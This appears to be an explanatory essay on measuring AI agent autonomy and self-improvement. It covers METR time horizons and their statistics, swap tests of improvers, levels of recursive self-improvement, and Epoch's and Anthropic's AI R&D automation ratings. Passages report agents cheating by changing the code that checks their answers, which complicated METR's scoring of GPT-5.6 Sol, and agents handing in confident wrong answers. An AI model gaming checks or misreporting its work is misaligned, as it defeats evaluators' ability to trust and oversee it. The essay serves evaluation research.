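Here p is the probability of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as t increases. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. METR estimates h and β separately for each agent.

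On these tasks, the logarithm of the time a human needs accounts for roughly 80% of the variation in agents' average success. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, rising from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

Part of the growth came from models getting stuck in loops less often, which is close to a gain in autonomy. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs by two models. The older one, a version of GPT-4, failed by repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 cases, and the newer one, o1, in 2 of 32. A person supervising the older model would have had to step in to break the loop. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failed runs, which a supervisor would also have to catch.

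### A worked example: Claude Opus 4.5

On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which together determine the whole curve.

The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are 1 at a success rate of 50% and 4 at 80%. Their natural logarithms, measured in logits, are 0 and 1.39. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes 3.42 doublings, so the slope is 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.4 logits per doubling. Each time the task length doubles, the odds of success fall by a third.

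An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than 289 minutes. The curve puts success there at about 43%, not far below the rate at half that length. In the other direction, the curve has to go a long way to reach high reliability:

| Success rate | Longest task, according to the curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

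The data are far too limited to support the last figure. The suite has 66 tasks of 30 seconds or less, so a 99% success rate on them means less than one failed task, and a single faulty task would change the answer. Kwa and colleagues don't claim a confident value even at 95%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon for similar reasons. Measuring one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on choices of method.

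Yet someone who wants to leave an agent unattended needs high success rates. If an agent with this curve does ten 27-minute jobs overnight, with an independent 80% chance of success on each, the chance that all ten succeed is about 11%. The data are best around the 50% horizon, but there are hardly any at the high success rates that decisions about supervision depend on.

The curve also combines two kinds of unreliability. A 50% success rate at a given task length could mean that the agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the other half. METR finds a mixture. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who can learn which tasks the agent always completes may be able to hand those over safely, even if its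 overall 99% horizon is a few seconds. Running the agent again is unlikely to help with the tasks it always fails.

The ranking of two versions of an agent can also depend on the success rate used. Suppose an agent has Opus 4.5's curve, and its revised version has a 50% horizon of only 200 minutes but a steeper slope of 0.6 logits per doubling. The revised version's 80% horizon is 40 minutes, up from 27, so it is worse at long tasks but more reliable at short ones. In the original study, 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, but for Opus 4.5 the 80% horizon is nearly 11 times shorter. Comparing only 50% horizons would therefore make Opus 4.5 look better against the earlier models than it does at 80%. Anyone claiming that an agent has become more autonomous should report both horizons.

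### How long is an hour?

The human times come from people who were new to the problem. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and says someone who already knew the project would usually be faster. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on a few real issues from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If the same ratio held across the suite, Opus 4.5's 289 minutes would correspond to 16 to 58 minutes of a maintainer's work.

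People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on the longer tasks, and METR's task lengths use only the times from successful attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for the failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

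A constant proportional error cancels when time horizons are compared, but an error that grows with task length doesn't. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR's stronger testers may have attempted the harder tasks, though the available data can't test this. If they did, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they do.

Equal proportional gains in time horizon may not be equal improvements, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that difficulty for the models barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both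 are tenfold gains. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is near the upper end of the flat range, where a small change in success rate can change the measured horizon a lot.

Changing the tasks can affect the measured horizon as much as changing the model. In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced the original suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320, while a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old tasks and 1.5 times on the new ones. Comparing GPT-5's old score with Opus 4.5's new one would give a factor of 2.3. METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, so two values labelled "1.1" may not be comparable if one predates the correction.

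### Overlapping intervals

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each horizon. On the new suite, Opus 4.5's horizon is 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729, and GPT-5's is 214 minutes, with an interval of 117 to 480. The two models may still be distinguishable, even though their intervals overlap over most of their length.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because both models attempted the same tasks. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the runs, so the intervals include the variation that comes from having picked easier or harder tasks of a given length. An easy selection raises both horizons, and a hard one lowers both. This shared error matters if one wants to know Opus 4.5's true horizon. It mostly drops out if one wants to know whether Opus 4.5 beats GPT-5. In symbols,

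Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where A and B are the logarithms of the two estimated horizons. The last term is large when the errors move together, and Kwa and colleagues say that they are highly correlated between models.

If the errors in the horizon estimates for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 were independent, the ratio of the two horizons would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 4, which is compatible with no difference. With an illustrative correlation of 0.9, the interval would shrink to about 1.1 to 2.1, which excludes equal horizons. To find the real interval, an evaluator would resample the shared tasks, recompute both horizons each time, and look at the spread of the ratio.

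When METR switched evaluation software, its estimate of the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes (49 to 171) to 78 minutes (39 to 150). The intervals overlap almost completely, but when METR compared the scores task by task, o3 had done significantly better on the old software. METR thinks the old scaffold slightly improved the model's performance. To attribute a gain to a new model, an evaluator would have to hold the scaffold fixed. But if a self-improving agent rewrites its own scaffold, a difference like this may be the improvement the evaluator wants to measure.

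This kind of paired comparison suits testing an agent before and after a revision, because the evaluator can give both versions the same tasks. It works only if some tasks are hard enough for the two versions to get different results.

### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026, few such tasks were left for the strongest models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the new suite "nearly saturated" within weeks of its release. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured how long humans took on only 5 of them, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

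METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours that month. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and says she doesn't take the specific number literally. Her colleague David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

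METR then estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, relaying a report in The Decoder, gives an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours and says that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR now notes on its tracker that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

Five tasks can't establish much, even in a paired comparison. The most favourable result possible is that the old version of an agent fails all five and the revised version solves all five. If neither version were better, and each task were equally likely to change in either direction, all five would change in the same direction one time in 16, which misses the usual 1-in-20 threshold for significance. An evaluator could still find a difference on somewhat shorter tasks, but a very strong agent solves most of those before and after the revision. A developer whose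 agent is already near the top of the suite could therefore make it much more autonomous and see no measurable change in its horizon.

An agent can also cheat by getting a passing score without doing the task, for instance by changing the code that checks its answer. METR searches its runs for cheating with language models, keyword searches and human reviewers, but then has to decide how to score the runs where it finds some. In June 2026 METR got three different horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the cheating, and considered none of them robust. METR's policy is to publish a horizon once it has an estimate it is confident in, and in August its tracker still had no entry for Sol.

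With so few long tasks, the result can easily depend on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose an agent honestly solves one of the five longest tasks, cheats on three and fails one. Its success rate is 80% if cheating counts as success, 20% if it counts as failure, and 50% if the evaluator discards those runs. Discarding them is defensible for a claim about capability, since the agent might have managed the tasks honestly. For a claim about autonomy, cheating should count as failure, because the agent didn't do the work as specified and a user would have to watch it more closely.

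METR has responded by building harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, presents its newest results, which evaluate public models on skills that matter for AI research. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes far longer tasks than the original suite, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. Longer tasks let the tests measure longer time horizons, but the first step of the method then takes much more human time. Ten human attempts at a 40-hour task take ten working weeks in total, and some of those attempts will fail.

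METR has also tried a measure with no pass mark, the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. Agents are more cost-effective than people below that budget and less so above it. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300. The two best models sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%. People had needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1%, though METR calls that figure very uncertain. Because the score is continuous, it can register small gains that a pass-or-fail test would miss. But it measures whether the agent is worth its cost, so an agent could score higher by getting cheaper without needing any less help.

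### When length matters less

METR's approach assumes that task length predicts well whether an agent will succeed. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) tests this on a much wider range of jobs, using more than 17,000 evaluations by workers of AI output on labour-market tasks. An output counted as a success if its acceptance rating was at least 7. The success rate fell as tasks got longer, but much more gradually than on METR's tasks. Newer models succeeded more often than older ones on the same tasks, and the improvement was similar in most job families.

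When an agent's success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer, a modest improvement can greatly lengthen its horizon. Suppose an improvement raises success from 50% to 60% on tasks of a given length, a gain of about 0.4 logits, and adds the same number of logits at every other length. With Opus 4.5's slope of 0.4 logits per doubling of task length, the horizon doubles. With a slope of 0.1, the same improvement multiplies the horizon by 16. For work where length has little effect on success, it is therefore better to report the success rate on a fixed set of tasks.

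The two sets of results can both be right. The program that checks METR's eight-hour task fails any solution that misses the target, even if the rest of it is good, while a worker may accept a long report with a few weak paragraphs. Longer tasks contain more places to go wrong, so all-or-nothing scoring should produce a steeper drop. Errors in the recorded task lengths would flatten the curve, and so would mixing occupations in which an hour's work differs in difficulty. METR's tasks are closer to the work of an agent that improves AI software. But the worker evaluations are a good reason not to assume that METR's time horizons also apply to research planning or writing, where people judge the result.

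### What a longer horizon leaves out

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, partly because the tasks are so unlike real work. Software scores all of them, none involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR lists these limits itself. Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features of real work such as novelty and a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on both messier and cleaner tasks. That supports the narrower use of the horizon to compare two versions of an agent, but not the conclusion that an agent with a five-hour horizon can do five hours of a researcher's job.

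Companies' own figures are lower. OpenAI reported in November that agents succeed alone on 35% of its research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts Google's 80% horizon on internal work at about nine minutes, shorter than his figure for OpenAI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two lead Epoch's index of general capability.

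One reason for the gap is that METR has already chosen the problem. An agent may be able to run an eight-hour experiment but not to tell which experiment is worth running, and a person who picks every task is still heavily involved in the research. METR's November update begins to test this kind of judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent's horizon on coding tasks could double several times without these results changing.

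Goals at work are also often unclear at the start. As Lee points out, people may not know what task needs doing, may revise the goal as they go, and may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. METR's instructions have to state a goal precisely enough for a program to check it, so someone has already turned a vague aim into a specification before timing begins, and the horizon doesn't include that person's time.

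The agent also has no one to ask, so the horizon doesn't measure whether it knows when to stop and ask. Two agents could each complete 50 of 100 five-hour tasks and so have the same success rate. If the first recognises the 50 it can't do and reports them as unfinished, a person working with it has only those 50 to deal with. If the second hands in 100 confident answers, half of them wrong, the person has to check all 100.

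## Testing whether a revised agent is better at improving itself

METR's time horizon can show that a revised agent finishes longer tasks alone, but not that it has become better at revising itself. That ability depends on the improver, the part of the system that proposes, tests and keeps changes. Given a week of computing time, one of two agents with the same horizon might produce a much stronger successor while the other produces nothing useful.

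### What a rising score can hide

If an agent revises itself for ten rounds, including its improver's instructions, and its benchmark score rises from 30 to 60, it has probably got better at the benchmark. But its improver may be no better than at the start, because an unchanged improver can also find ten useful changes in a row.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) separates claims about the final system from claims about the process that produced it. A process claim might be that gains accumulate over rounds, that a second run of the whole loop would produce gains again, or that a later improver is better than an earlier one. Each needs its own evidence. For example, a later improver can be better than an earlier one even if the agent's score never rose steadily.

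Sometimes the agent's score rises even though the agent hasn't improved. A loop might try 99 changes, none of which affects the agent's true ability, and keep each one that beats the best development score so far. Because the scores are noisy, some will do so by luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that such a loop accepts about four changes on average, and that its score rises by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the agent appears to gain 5 points. The calculation assumes that errors are normally distributed and independent between candidates, but they often aren't independent when every candidate faces the same tasks. An evaluator can estimate the false gain in a real loop by running it with shuffled feedback. Testing the agent on held-out tasks, which played no part in choosing the changes, removes this bias.

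Testing on held-out tasks still doesn't separate the effect of the agent from that of its improver. In an ordinary run both change at once, so each improver works only on the agent from its own round. The table gives made-up gains for all four combinations of agent and improver.

| Expected gain in one round | Original improver | Revised improver |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from the original agent | 10 points | 12 points |
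| Starting from the revised agent | 3 points | 5 points |

The revised improver is 2 points better on either agent, but someone following the run would see a gain of 10 points and then a gain of 5, and might conclude that the improver had got worse. The second gain is smaller because the revised agent has less room to improve. The opposite error is also possible. In an example from Chen, Zhu and Zheng, two agents have the same score, but any improver gains 0.1 from the first and 0.8 from the second. An unchanged improver that moved from the first agent to the second would seem to have become eight times as effective.

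The paper also proves a general version of this. If the agent's state fully determines which improver works on it, ordinary runs can't show how much the improver contributes, no matter how many there are. The evaluator has to try an improver on an agent it wouldn't normally work on.

### The swap test

Chen, Zhu and Zheng's swap test compares the old improvement procedure, P, with the revised one, P′, in four steps.

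1. The evaluator makes identical copies of one starting agent.
2. Half the copies go to P and half to P′. Every copy gets the same budget of computing, model calls, development tasks and human help.
3. Each improver runs its full loop on each of its copies separately.
4. The evaluator scores the resulting agents on held-out tasks, using a grader that neither improver can influence.

J(P) is the average held-out score of the agents that P produces from this start and budget. The revised improver is better if

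J(P′) > J(P)

Since both improvers begin with the same agent, the one with the higher final score also has the larger gain.

The hard part is deciding what belongs to the agent and what belongs to the improver. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes this division for robots. The robot's control policy and memory are part of the starting agent, so they must be the same in both arms. The code that produces updates and the improver's records of earlier revisions move with the improver. If those records contain solutions to the test tasks, P′ has an advantage unrelated to its skill at improving. Chen, Zhu and Zheng rejected a comparison by a system called SwarmRSI for a similar reason, because the research notes it inherited carried pieces of solutions into the new tasks.

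Han and colleagues also suggest running the comparison in two ways. In one, both improvers learn from the same recorded experience, which tests how well they use it. In the other, each improver gathers its own experience, so it can also benefit from choosing better experiments.

In some systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a single program does the tasks and edits itself, so an evaluator can have the old and new versions each rewrite a copy of the original program. This tests whether the new version is better at improving the original, but not whether it is better at improving its own current code. Evaluators who report a swap test should therefore name the starting agent, or the set of starting agents they averaged over.

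If engineers restart crashed runs of P′ but not those of P, J(P′) partly measures the engineers' work. Allowing no human help in either arm shows what each improver achieves on its own.

A higher J also isn't the same as more autonomy. If P needs ten interventions per run to reach a score of 40 and P′ needs only two, then P′ is more autonomous at improvement, although J(P′) = J(P). To detect this difference, the evaluator has to log interventions as well as scores.

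Researchers often run a different comparison, in which one full run is allowed to revise its improver and another must keep the original. This tests whether being able to revise the improver improves results over a run. But the two runs soon have different agents, so the last improver and the first are never tested on the same starting agent. The run with the changing improver might do better because an early change happened to produce an agent that was easy to improve.

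### How many runs are enough?

Suppose that P lifts the agent from 30 to 40 on average, and P′ lifts identical copies from 30 to 41. Separate runs of the same improver end with scores that have a standard deviation of 4 points. With five runs per arm, the standard error of the difference is

√(4²/5 + 4²/5) ≈ 2.5

The 95% interval around the 1-point advantage runs from about −5 to +7, so the result is compatible with P′ being clearly worse, equal or much better.

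To plan a larger test, the evaluator picks the smallest advantage worth detecting, d, and uses

runs per arm ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of size d if it exists. With σ = 4 and d = 3, this gives about 28 runs per arm, or 56 in total. Five runs per arm would detect a true 3-point advantage only about one time in five. Detecting a 1-point advantage would take about 250 runs per arm.

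Scoring the same five agents on more tasks makes their scores more precise, but it doesn't show how a sixth run would turn out, so it can't replace more runs. Pairing the runs can help, as it does when two models attempt the same tasks. If the starting agents vary and both improvers get a copy of each one, 14 pairs would be enough to detect a 3-point difference between the improvers, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between paired results.

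Whether 56 runs are practical depends on what the agent is improving. In Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026), *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, a coding agent writes and repairs control programs for a simulated robot. Successful attempts cost under $10 each in model fees and failed ones up to about $120, so 56 runs would cost less than $7,000. A-Evolve-Training, by contrast, needed several weeks to refine one model. At three weeks per run, 56 runs in sequence would take more than three years. A company whose models help build their successors can't repeat last year's development with the old improver.

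Most researchers don't report repeating even the loops that cost little to run. Chen, Zhu and Zheng looked at 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving and found that only 20 evaluated the results of two or more full runs. In 66 of them, the researchers ran the loop once or didn't state the number of runs.

### Levels of evidence for a better improver

Several rubrics distinguish changing a self-improving system from making it better. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an early one by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which has three levels. The lowest is self-modification that need not improve anything, as when a computer virus alters its own code. The next, weak recursive self-improvement, raises performance within a fixed framework, with diminishing returns. The highest, strong recursive self-improvement, increases the system's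 ability to improve itself.

*The Last AI Built by Humans* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses five levels, which Bai and colleagues describe as running from carrying out improvements to improving the improvement process itself. Bai and colleagues place their own system at the first three levels because it carries out improvements, chooses between strategies and gathers experience, but never revises its own method.

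Duan and colleagues divide level 5 in two. A system is at structural level 5 if it inherits and reuses changes to its improver. It reaches effective level 5 only when an independent assessment shows that its successors are better when given comparable budgets. An agent that saved a worse prompt for its improver and used it in every later round would be at structural level 5 but not effective level 5.

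Robotics papers from October 2026 make a similar distinction. Han and colleagues define four levels. At L0, a robot adjusts during one attempt and then loses the adjustment. At L1, it keeps what it learned. At L2, it revises part of its learning process and uses the revision later. L3 requires a swap test in which the revised process produces larger gains than the original from the same starting point with the same resources.

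Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) use six levels in *Who Improves the Robot?* because they also ask whether the gain extends beyond the task the robot practised. They define a task by the sequence of skills it needs. Lifting a cup from a table and lifting it from the top of a cabinet are the same task, but fetching it from a closed cabinet is a different one, because the robot must also open the door. By this definition, only two of the seven systems they examined had clearly been tested on tasks other than those they had practised.

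| Rubric | The system revises its improver and keeps the revision | A controlled comparison favours the revised improver |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Structural level 5 | Effective level 5 |
| Han and colleagues | L2 | L3 |
| Zhou and colleagues | L2 on one task, L4 across tasks, if the robot's score rises | L5, across tasks |

The top levels differ in difficulty. For L5, Zhou and colleagues require every updated improver to beat its predecessor, so a single useless update fails the test. They also assign L0 to any robot that relies on people to intervene or label data during improvement, so a robot that cut its human help from ten hours a round to one would stay at L0. Han and colleagues record human involvement separately, so a robot could reach L3 with a lot of help. Their approach is better suited to tracking autonomy because it shows whether the improver got better, needed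 less help, or both.

Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, use a stricter standard for recursion. They distinguish the robot's learning procedure from the improver that revises it. For example, a coding model might rewrite the reward code used to train a robot. If the new code trains better robots in a fair test, the system can meet Han and colleagues' L3 even though the coding model never changed. On Luo and colleagues' ladder, this is only an improved learning procedure. Recursion also requires that lessons from earlier repairs make the improver's next revision better, and that the improved improver then helps produce its own next improvement. A single swap test can't establish that the improver contributes to its own next improvement, so they propose a two-round experiment.

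I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" depends on this second round of improvement, because a one-off gain in the learning procedure might not lead to further gains. But even a one-off gain may matter to someone deciding how closely to supervise an agent.

In reviews covering robots, Zhou and colleagues found no robotic system that reached L5, and Luo and colleagues found no study on physical robots that had isolated a gain from recursion.

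### What the main software systems tested

Software agents are easier to test because an evaluator can copy them exactly and run them many times. Researchers were working on ways to check self-revisions long before language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a design for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite would help. His earlier success-story algorithm undid self-changes that failed to make the program earn reward faster over the long term. Current systems follow the second approach and rely on test results.

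STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023), starts with a short program that asks a language model for better versions of a piece of code and keeps the one that scores best. STOP then runs this improver on its own source code. It is one of the few swap tests, because it compared the original and revised improvers on the same tasks, with the same initial solutions and matched budgets. Chen, Zhu and Zheng class the outcome as mixed. Over successive revisions, the improver got better with GPT-4 but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5.

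The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. These large gains show that the agent got better at coding. The main evidence about its improver is a control run that kept the original improver fixed and did worse. This supports the claim that letting the improver change was useful, but the experiment did not compare the final and original improvers on the same starting agent.

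Hyperagents (2026) divides the system into a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which revises it. The paper tested whether a system that had evolved on some tasks would improve faster on others. The experiment resembles a swap test and was classified as one in two separate codings. Chen, Zhu and Zheng then ruled it out because the task agent was transferred along with the meta agent, so a better task agent could have produced the advantage even if the meta agent had learned nothing about improving.

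MetaRSI ran a cleaner comparison. It gave one copy of a released system to the original improver and another to the revised improver. With the same budget and no access to the test data, the original improver raised the system's score by 4.9 points and the revised one raised it by 7.2. If results vary between runs as much as in the worked example, reliably detecting this 2.3-point difference would take about 48 runs of each improver.

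AIDE², in which an outer agent rewrites the scaffold of an inner research agent, also tried to compare how well different agents make improvements, but reported that the result was inconclusive.

These cases are typical of the wider literature. Of the 90 studies, Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 26 that claimed that a revised agent was better at improving itself. They sorted these 26 by the comparison each study made.

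| Comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| Old and revised improver, same start, matched budget | 4 |
| Old and revised improver, same start, budget not stated as matched | 3 |
| Full runs with a changing and a fixed improver | 7 |
| Another comparison, such as with a different method | 9 |
| None | 3 |

In 22 of the 23 studies with a comparison, the researchers' own system performed better. These results would be stronger evidence if more of the comparisons tested whether the revised agent was better at improving itself.

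The exact counts are somewhat uncertain. An AI assistant did the first reading of all the studies and made many errors, although an independent coder then went through every improver comparison. The two codings agreed on the type of comparison in 81% of cases before differences were resolved. The search also covered only papers that mention recursive self-improvement in their title or abstract. But the same gap appears in a separate set of 20 well-known works, mostly from outside that search. Eight claim a better improver, and only STOP ran a matched swap test.

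### Could the agent simply have tried more often?

A loop that tests many candidates and keeps the best will usually improve on its first attempt. To show that learning from earlier rounds helps, the evaluator has to compare the loop with independent attempts given the same budget.

In each of eight campaigns, Bai and colleagues compared a robot program that a coding agent had repaired with one that it had written from scratch. The repaired program did better in all eight when tested on hidden arrangements of the objects on the robot's table. If neither method were better, this would happen by chance only once in 256 times. They then compared the repaired program with the best of several fresh attempts, using the same amount of selection on each side. The repaired program did better in five campaigns and worse in three. Chance alone would produce at least five wins out of eight more than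 a third of the time.

In three further campaigns, the agent could build on its previous program but didn't receive the usual feedback from the development layouts. It kept most of its advantage over fresh attempts, so having a decent program to start from apparently mattered more than the feedback. This is weak evidence because all three campaigns used the same task. The coding agent's own method stayed the same throughout, so none of these gains came from the agent becoming better at improving programs.

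Wang and colleagues (2026) found that agents that automatically revise their own scaffolds did not consistently beat simple extra sampling when both had the same budget. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that only 33 of their 90 studies compared the system with any alternative on a clearly matched budget.

Lu gives a small example in which a revised improver clearly beats the old one but isn't the best choice. A learner must discover a hidden rule by asking a teacher 12 questions, which a separate program picks. Halfway through the experiment, Lu changed which inputs were common. With a fixed question-picking program, the learner could be certain of its answers on an average of 9% of inputs while it was still learning. With a program that carried over its earlier revisions and kept revising, the average was 50%. A simple greedy rule, which picked each question using only the current sample of inputs,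 did even better with less computation.

Every learner in this experiment also answered perfectly after the twelfth question. An evaluator who looked only at final scores would have found J(P′) = J(P) and missed the difference. The same can happen in any swap test whose budget is large enough for both improvers to reach the maximum score. Testing at several budgets, including small ones, avoids this.

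The swap test also omits the resources used to create P′. If revising the improver took as much computing as 50 ordinary runs, a small advantage might never make up for it. This doesn't matter for a claim that P′ is better, but it does for a claim that self-improvement will speed up over many rounds, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng ask for repeated swap tests that include the total resources used.

### The self-improvement coefficient

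The coefficient κ, from *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, is the growth in capability per unit of resources that the agent itself sets to work:

κ = growth in capability / agent-initiated resources

If an agent uses 1,000 hours of computing to raise its score from 30 to 40, κ is 0.01 points per hour. If it then uses 500 hours to go from 40 to 48, κ rises to 0.016.

The revised agent looks 60% better at making improvements, but the second round started from a different agent, which may have been easier to improve. The swap test was designed to avoid this problem. A one-point gain may also not mean the same at a score of 40 as at 30.

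κ could also rise as autonomy falls, because its denominator counts only agent-initiated resources. Suppose people launch 250 of the 500 hours in the second round themselves. If the agent reaches the same score, the denominator halves and κ doubles to 0.032, even though the agent did less of the work alone. An evaluator would have to count the resources that people contributed, or subtract the growth that those resources produced.

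Both problems disappear if the old and revised improvers start from the same agent and launch the same amount of computing without help. But then their κ values have the same denominator, so comparing κ is the same as comparing gains. In the worked example, the revised improver's κ would be 11/10 = 1.1 times the old one's, and this ratio would have all the uncertainty of the 1-point difference in gains. The published values of κ come from synthetic data, so they illustrate the calculation but don't measure any real agent.

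## Measuring the share of AI research done by AI

A company whose models help build their successors can't run a swap test on its own development, because its improver includes its own staff. But it can list the tasks that go into making a new model and record how much of each one AI does. The result depends heavily on how the company draws up the list, who rates the tasks, and how much weight each task gets.

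### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US occupations and their tasks. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed for that occupation is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) proposes a more detailed list of tasks for AI research alone.

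The list has over sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the research cycle. The fourth category, "Run", starts with something like a finished benchmark and its supporting software and ends with a set of results. It covers monitoring training and evaluation runs, keeping large computer clusters healthy, and keeping the models that customers use stable. Epoch tried to list two parts of a task separately if AI might take them over at very different times. It went into the most detail on tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI can do them.

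Each task has a rating from 0 to 5.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, in the same way as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive, and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
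| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the output |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Monitoring and repairing a training run illustrates the scale. At level 2, an engineer watches the run and asks a model to explain an odd reading. At level 3, the engineer tells the model to search the logs for a fault and test two possible fixes, then picks one. At level 4, the engineer asks the model to keep the run healthy and approves the restart it proposes. At level 5, the model restarts the run without waiting for approval, and the engineer may hear about it the next morning.

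Epoch's researchers drew up the list from published literature and brainstorming, and rated the tasks by their own judgement of what current AI can automate. They call this "quite subjective" and invite AI researchers to correct it. They also suggest better evidence, including companies' internal benchmarks and usage logs. For now the list is more useful than the ratings, because when a benchmark score rises, readers can check which of the sixty-odd tasks the benchmark covers.

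The rubric has two gaps as a scale of autonomy. It sets no standard of quality, so a company could move a task from level 3 to level 4 by accepting worse work. It also doesn't limit how often the supervisor at level 4 corrects the AI. OpenAI's research intern could reach level 4 on many tasks even though people stepped in on more than half of the longer tasks it succeeded at.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

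In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applied Epoch's scale to the company's own work. The description of the method below comes mostly from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents.
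2. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 kinds of task. Of these, 378 are at the finest level, which works out at about 40 sampled tasks each.
3. Claude investigated how Anthropic carries out these tasks and how much AI contributes.
4. Separate Claude raters assigned each an automation level, from AL0 to AL5.
5. Anthropic added up the share of its research and development at each level.

In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% was at AL3 or above, so AL3 alone accounted for more than 64%. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude was "not operating fully autonomously for any measured subset" of the work.

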